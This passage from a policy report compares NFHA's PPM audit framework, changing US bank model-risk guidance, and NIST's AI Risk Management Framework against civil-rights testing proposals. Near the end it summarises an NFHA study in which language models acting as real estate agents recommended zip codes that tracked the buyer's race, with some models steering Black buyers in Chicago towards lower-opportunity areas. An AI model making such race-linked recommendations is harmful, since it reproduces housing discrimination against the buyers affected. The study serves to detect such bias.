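The two methods would treat the credit models from the earlier example differently. Model A approved Black applicants at 0.70 times the white rate. If a similar criterion applied to lending, the lender would have to justify that ratio but could still pass without looking for a better model. A PPM auditor would ask for evidence that no other model could meet the lender's objective with less discrimination, and Model B, with a ratio of 0.86, might be able to do so. But the lender could ignore the auditor's recommendation, and the public might never hear of it.

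BABL AI's staff say that an audit needs a definite outcome, while a risk assessment can end in an open list of concerns. By those definitions, PPM is closer to a risk assessment.

The BABL AI staff warn that when audits have pass criteria, companies can shop around for a lenient auditor, and auditors have a commercial reason to make their tests easy. They also point out that New York's law does not require a tool to pass. An employer can comply by having an audit done and publishing a summary.

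### The bank guidance since April 2026

The 2011 guidance gave banks reason to do some of what a PPM auditor would ask for, such as independent validation and a review of each model at least once a year. An auditor could present PPM as an extension of that work.

The Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced the guidance on 17 April 2026. The new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", which is even further from the definition the coalition wanted. The regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank only for failing to follow it, although they can still act against legal violations and unsafe practices. They still recommend critical review by objective experts, but place less weight on the experts' position in the organisation.

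The new guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, and the regulators plan to ask for information about how banks use them, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC, which supervises national banks, also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models that had an appendix on compliance.

PPM never depended on the bank guidance for legal force, and the guidance did not cover the tenant-screening company. But banks now have less regulatory reason to agree to a demanding voluntary audit. The National Fair Housing Alliance makes a related argument about fair lending supervision in general. Citing a 2026 study by Emily Black and colleagues, it says that much of lenders' effective compliance work depended on regulators' expectations and could disappear without a similar incentive.

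### Who has used PPM

Nearly all the evidence that PPM has been used comes from the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA). In November 2022, NFHA reported that Ohio's state government was using PPM to help officials ensure that the state's systems were responsible. NFHA's staff had used it to audit an automated valuation model, which estimates the price of a home, and were auditing an image model that infers age and gender. NFHA did not name either model's owner or report any findings, so it is unclear from its account whether PPM led anyone to change a system.

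NFHA also reported more than 300 downloads and 265 attendees at two webinars, which are signs of interest rather than use. When PPM appeared, VantageScore, a credit scoring company, welcomed it in a statement reported in National Mortgage News' *A.I. decisioning audit structure launched by housing group*. The statement supported "initiatives like this" but did not commit the company to an audit.

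NFHA was still promoting PPM on 14 August 2026, in a letter to Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee. NFHA urged Congress and regulators to use PPM to check AI models before and after companies deploy them. The letter's long list of NFHA's related work includes PPM but apparently no report of an audit that used it. NFHA also called for independent third-party audits in housing and finance, citing two of its other comment letters.

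## Did the January 2023 framework adopt what NFHA proposed?

The AI RMF covers most of what NFHA wanted organisations to do when managing an AI system, but not the legal tests at the centre of the coalition letter. NIST counts harm to people as a risk and includes fairness testing, independent assessors and diverse teams. It never mentions disparate impact or less discriminatory alternatives in the main text. The similarities are weak evidence of NFHA's influence, because NIST and NFHA drew on some of the same sources.

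### The framework and two related documents

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions. Govern covers an organisation's policies, staff and lines of responsibility. Map covers working out what a system is for, whom it could affect and which laws apply. Measure covers testing the system, and Manage covers deciding what to do about the results. Each function is divided into numbered outcomes called subcategories, such as Measure 2.11. An organisation may choose the subcategories that suit it, as they are not a checklist.

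NIST also names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, one of which is "fair – with harmful bias managed". It relates fairness to equality, equity and discrimination, but sets no test for it because ideas of fairness vary by culture and by how a system is used. It warns that a system can make balanced predictions across demographic groups and still be unfair, for example if people with disabilities cannot use it.

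The Playbook is an online companion with suggested actions for each subcategory. The current version cites work from 2024, so some of its text may be newer than the framework. The AI RMF refers readers to the final version of Special Publication 1270 for more about bias.

### Ten proposals compared

The table's last column rates only the framework. Most of the proposals come from the coalition letter, but the decision not to proceed comes from PPM.

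| Proposal | AI RMF 1.0 | Playbook | In the framework? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count harm to people as risk | Section 1.1; Map 5.1 | Impact assessments that include affected communities | Adopted |
| Test for fairness | Measure 2.11 | Detailed steps and metrics | Adopted in general terms |
| Test for disparate impact by name | None | Definition under Govern 1.1, but no instruction to test | Absent |
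| Look for less discriminatory alternatives | None; Manage 2.1 covers only non-AI alternatives | Model selection that considers bias | Absent |
| Use independent assessors | Measure 1.3 | Separate development and testing teams | Adopted |
| Employ diverse teams | Govern 3.1 | Hiring policies that promote diversity | Adopted |
| Comply with civil rights law | Govern 1.1, on legal requirements generally | Nondiscrimination as an example | Adopted in general terms |
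| Consider not proceeding | Manage 1.1 | Reminder that AI may be the wrong solution | Adopted |
| Monitor the system in use | Measure 2.4; Manage 4.1 | Monitoring for bias above a set tolerance | Adopted in general terms |
| Publish assessments | None; Govern 4.2 covers communication about impacts | A policy on public disclosure | Absent |

NIST defines risk by how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be, including for individuals and communities. This achieves much of what the coalition wanted from a wider definition of "model risk", although NIST did not redefine that banking term. NIST also recognised that a system can harm people who don't use it, as the ACLU had pointed out in correcting the coalition's wording.

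Measure 1.3 is the closest match to what the coalition proposed. The coalition would have accepted either independent internal staff or a third party, and NIST allows internal experts who were not front-line developers, independent assessors, or both. But NIST says only that these people should be "involved" in assessments, whereas the coalition wanted them to carry out the assessments.

Measure 2.11 is much less demanding than the coalition's discrimination risk assessment. It is a single sentence under which an organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results. The lender in the earlier example could satisfy it by recording the gap in Model A's approvals, without looking for Model B.

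The Playbook gives more detailed suggestions under *Measure*, which include identifying the groups at risk, measuring differences between them, defining an acceptable difference and deciding what to do if the system exceeds it. It also suggests checking for inputs that may stand in for demographic traits, such as credit scores and ZIP codes. A lender that followed these suggestions would probably discover the gap in Model A's approvals. However, the lender would still set the acceptable difference itself, subject to the law, and NIST does not tell it to prefer the less discriminatory of two adequate models.

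NIST defines disparate impact in *Govern*, the Playbook's chapter on policies and responsibilities. The definition covers only the first step of the legal test and leaves out whether the practice serves a legitimate interest and whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. NIST uses the term to illustrate how complicated legal requirements can be. It adds that some methods of reducing bias use demographic data and could conflict with the ban on disparate treatment, a concern similar to the one HUD raised in 2026.

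NIST discussed the law further in Special Publication 1270, *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which cites the 0.80 rule of thumb from employment law, known as the four-fifths rule. It also notes that federal appeals courts disagree about whether a plaintiff must show that a disparity is practically as well as statistically significant. Suppose a lender receives 50,000 applications from each of two groups and approves 60 percent of one and 59 percent of the other. Chance alone would rarely produce that gap, but the ratio of the approval rates is 0.98. Some courts might accept the statistical result alone, while others would also ask whether so small a difference matters.

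The framework's wording on monitoring has a gap that PPM was meant to close. Under Measure 2.4 and Manage 4.1, an organisation monitors a system in use and plans for appeals, incidents and the system's retirement, but neither subcategory mentions comparing protected classes. A company that tracked only its overall rejection rate could miss a change like the one in the tenant-screening example and still claim to have followed both.

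The Playbook suggests that organisations have a policy about disclosing audits, impact assessments and test results, but an organisation could meet that suggestion with a policy of disclosing very little.

NIST went further than the coalition in two places. Measure 3.3 includes a way for affected communities to report problems and appeal a system's outcomes, as the Center for Democracy & Technology had wanted. NIST also wrote that development and deployment should stop when a system's risks are unacceptable, such as when severe harm is occurring.

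### Evidence of influence

NFHA could have influenced Special Publication 1270, since NIST had the coalition letter six months before it published the final version. In the acknowledgments, NIST thanked everyone who had commented on the draft, which includes NFHA, and called the comments "essential for improving the paper", but it didn't specify which comments led to which changes. The Center for Democracy & Technology and the Chamber of Commerce had also drawn NIST's attention to anti-discrimination law.

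NIST had another source of fair lending expertise. Patrick Hall, one of Special Publication 1270's six authors, had co-written a 2021 article on machine learning from a US fair lending perspective. NIST cites the article beside the definition of disparate impact in its Playbook.

NIST drew on Special Publication 1270 for the AI RMF and used the same three categories of bias in both: systemic, computational and statistical, and human-cognitive. These categories describe where bias comes from but do not help a lender decide whether a model is unlawful. The coalition may have helped to shape the legal discussion in Special Publication 1270, but NIST left most of that discussion out of the framework.

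PPM and the AI RMF would look alike even if NIST's staff had never read PPM, because PPM drew on NIST's own bias proposal and on the 2011 bank guidance. NIST cites that guidance repeatedly in the Playbook, including under Measure 1.3.

NIST says organisations can adapt the AI RMF to a particular use by writing a "profile", and its two examples are a hiring profile and a "fair housing profile". The second example suggests a connection with NFHA's field, but NIST gave no source for either, and "fair housing" is the ordinary American name for this area of law.

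Other housing specialists were advising NIST. Axelrod, Stern and colleagues (2022) wrote *Comments on NIST Initial Draft of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* as staff of the Urban Institute, a research organisation, though not on its behalf. Two of the four worked in its Housing Finance Policy Center. The four mentioned an earlier listening session with NIST about the concept paper. NIST also wrote in the AI RMF that "many small group meetings" had informed the framework, so NFHA could have advised NIST without appearing on a comment list. It is unclear whether NIST has ever credited NFHA individually.

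### Was the general wording justified?

NIST had good reasons to avoid a specific legal test. It wrote the AI RMF for voluntary use in every sector, by organisations as different as a mortgage lender and a factory that uses AI to inspect parts. A test from American statutes would have fitted poorly with the catalogue of outcomes NIST had promised, and courts do not agree on how to measure disparate impact. NIST also told organisations to follow any existing rules on acceptable risk, so a lender was still bound by the legal test even though the framework left it out.

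Later events strengthen this argument. The CFPB's repeal of the disparate impact test in Regulation B took effect in July 2026. If NIST had built the framework around that test, that part would then have been out of date, whereas Govern 1.1 does not need to be amended when the law changes.

However, general wording allows organisations to do very little if they want to. NIST does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should accept to achieve its goals (its risk tolerance). Where no established guidelines exist, it tells organisations to define a reasonable tolerance themselves. But, as Axelrod and colleagues argued in May 2022, a business and a person of colour applying for a loan may have very different tolerances for the same risk.

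NFHA also complained that the first draft named no protected trait, not even race or gender, which it said felt "intentionally vague". In the final version, neither the fairness section nor the tables of subcategories name race or sex. NIST could have listed race and sex as examples without imposing American law, just as it gave fair housing as an example of a profile.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Framing the Risk Management Framework* takes a more favourable view and interprets the Measure function as a call for regular testing of fairness, safety and other characteristics. That is a fair reading of NIST's intentions, but an advocate who relied on it in a dispute with a lender would have to concede that the framework is voluntary and sets no standard for passing the tests.

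The National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advised the president, looked to other agencies to supply what the framework lacked. Its *Implementing the NIST AI RMF with a Rights Respecting Approach* (2023) addressed the government's own use of the AI RMF. The committee said that agencies responsible for civil rights statutes, including the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, must be able to investigate algorithmic discrimination on their own initiative. It wanted them to have more money and staff, and to consider setting up specialised offices. If these agencies supplied and enforced specific tests, it would matter less that NIST's guidance is general. But this depends on their willingness to act, and HUD and the CFPB have since moved away from disparate impact.

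### What NFHA still wanted in 2026

NFHA has continued to ask NIST for explicit testing. Its letter of 31 March 2026, co-signed by 17 other organisations, was about NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for testing language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft, which is separate from the AI RMF.

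The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) returns to several gaps in the AI RMF. The signatories wanted explicit discrimination testing, and they wanted evaluators to report performance separately for each protected class in uses such as housing and lending. They also wanted NIST to recommend what to do when an evaluation finds harm.

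NFHA gave no figures in the letter for its own test of housing recommendations. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (Samad, Lam and colleagues, 2026), a June paper from NFHA's Responsible AI Lab, probably reports the results. The match is uncertain because the letter mentions a "judge model" and the paper does not.

Samad and colleagues tested seven language models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Llama 3.1, all since replaced by newer models. They told each model to act as a real estate agent and recommend five zip codes to a buyer moving from out of state. They varied the buyer's race (Black, Hispanic, white or unstated) and the city (Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles or New York).

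The researchers used three kinds of prompt. The simplest gave only the buyer's race, if any. The next added one of four sets of preferences, such as a quiet area with good schools. The last also told the model to infer the buyer's priorities and use them, which they hoped would reduce bias. This produced nine prompts for each buyer and city. They ran each prompt 20 times, for 2,880 runs per model and 20,160 in total.

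For each model and city, they calculated the correlation between the share of a zip code's residents who were of the buyer's race and how often the model recommended that zip code. A positive correlation means the model favoured areas with more residents of the buyer's race. Each cell in the table gives the number of statistically significant correlations in the published results, out of 28 combinations of model and city.

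| Information in the prompt | Black buyer | Hispanic buyer | White buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race only | 6 positive | 5 positive, 1 negative | 6 positive |
| Race and preferences | 6 positive, 2 negative | 1 positive, 5 negative | 10 positive, 1 negative |
| Race, preferences and inferred priorities | 5 positive | 1 positive, 4 negative | 10 positive |

Chance would produce about four significant results in each row, split between positive and negative, so the 17 positive results for race alone are unlikely to be noise. The largest correlation was 0.90, for Mistral Large and Black buyers in Los Angeles. Still, most combinations showed no significant correlation. Adding preferences raised the total from 18 to 25, but all the increase came from negative correlations. Inferring priorities did not reliably help.

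A positive correlation does not prove steering, however. A model that sent every buyer to mostly white areas would show a positive correlation for white buyers even though it treated everyone the same. This may explain some of the results for white buyers, since in Houston, models that inferred priorities also directed Black and Hispanic buyers towards whiter zip codes.

The Chicago results are more convincing because they compare buyers who made the same request. For families looking for good schools, parks and safety, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 recommended majority-Black zip codes on the South Side to Black buyers and mainly the North Side to the other buyers. Many of those South Side zip codes scored low on an index of income, employment and similar measures.

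The choice of what to measure can hide a problem like this. In *Assessing Sources of Bias*, an earlier part of the same project, Samad, Lam and colleagues (2025) had language models describe 800 properties. The tone was highly positive throughout and changed little when the prompt included race. A company that tested only the tone of its property descriptions could record a good result under Measure 2.11 without ever examining where its system sent buyers. The National Fair Housing Alliance warned in April that such narrow benchmarks could give organisations "false confidence".

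A general test would probably miss the differences between cities, which supports NFHA's request for benchmarks designed for housing. But because of those differences, a system that passed a national housing benchmark could still steer buyers in a city the benchmark did not cover.

NFHA's next letter to NIST, on 6 October 2026, was about a broader draft on evaluating AI systems, which NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) had announced in August. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letters*, the eight signatories praised the draft's structure but wanted more help finding risks that nobody had yet identified. They asked NIST to involve affected people in setting the criteria for an acceptable result, a decision that the AI RMF leaves largely to the organisation. They also asked for "starter packs" for sectors such as housing and lending,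 which would serve much the same purpose as the fair housing profile NIST had mentioned in 2023. NFHA's summary of the letter does not mention disparate impact.

### The revision of the AI RMF

By August 2026, NIST was revising version 1.0 but had not replaced it. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to the web version of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). NIST plans to update the Playbook after revising the framework.

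Of the proposals that NIST clearly adopted, the one for diverse teams is most at risk from the instruction. Govern 3 is about "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility", so NIST can hardly comply without rewriting or deleting Govern 3. The instruction does not mention bias or discrimination, so NIST could keep Measure 2.11 as it stands. The fairness section is more at risk than Measure 2.11 because it defines fairness partly in terms of equity.
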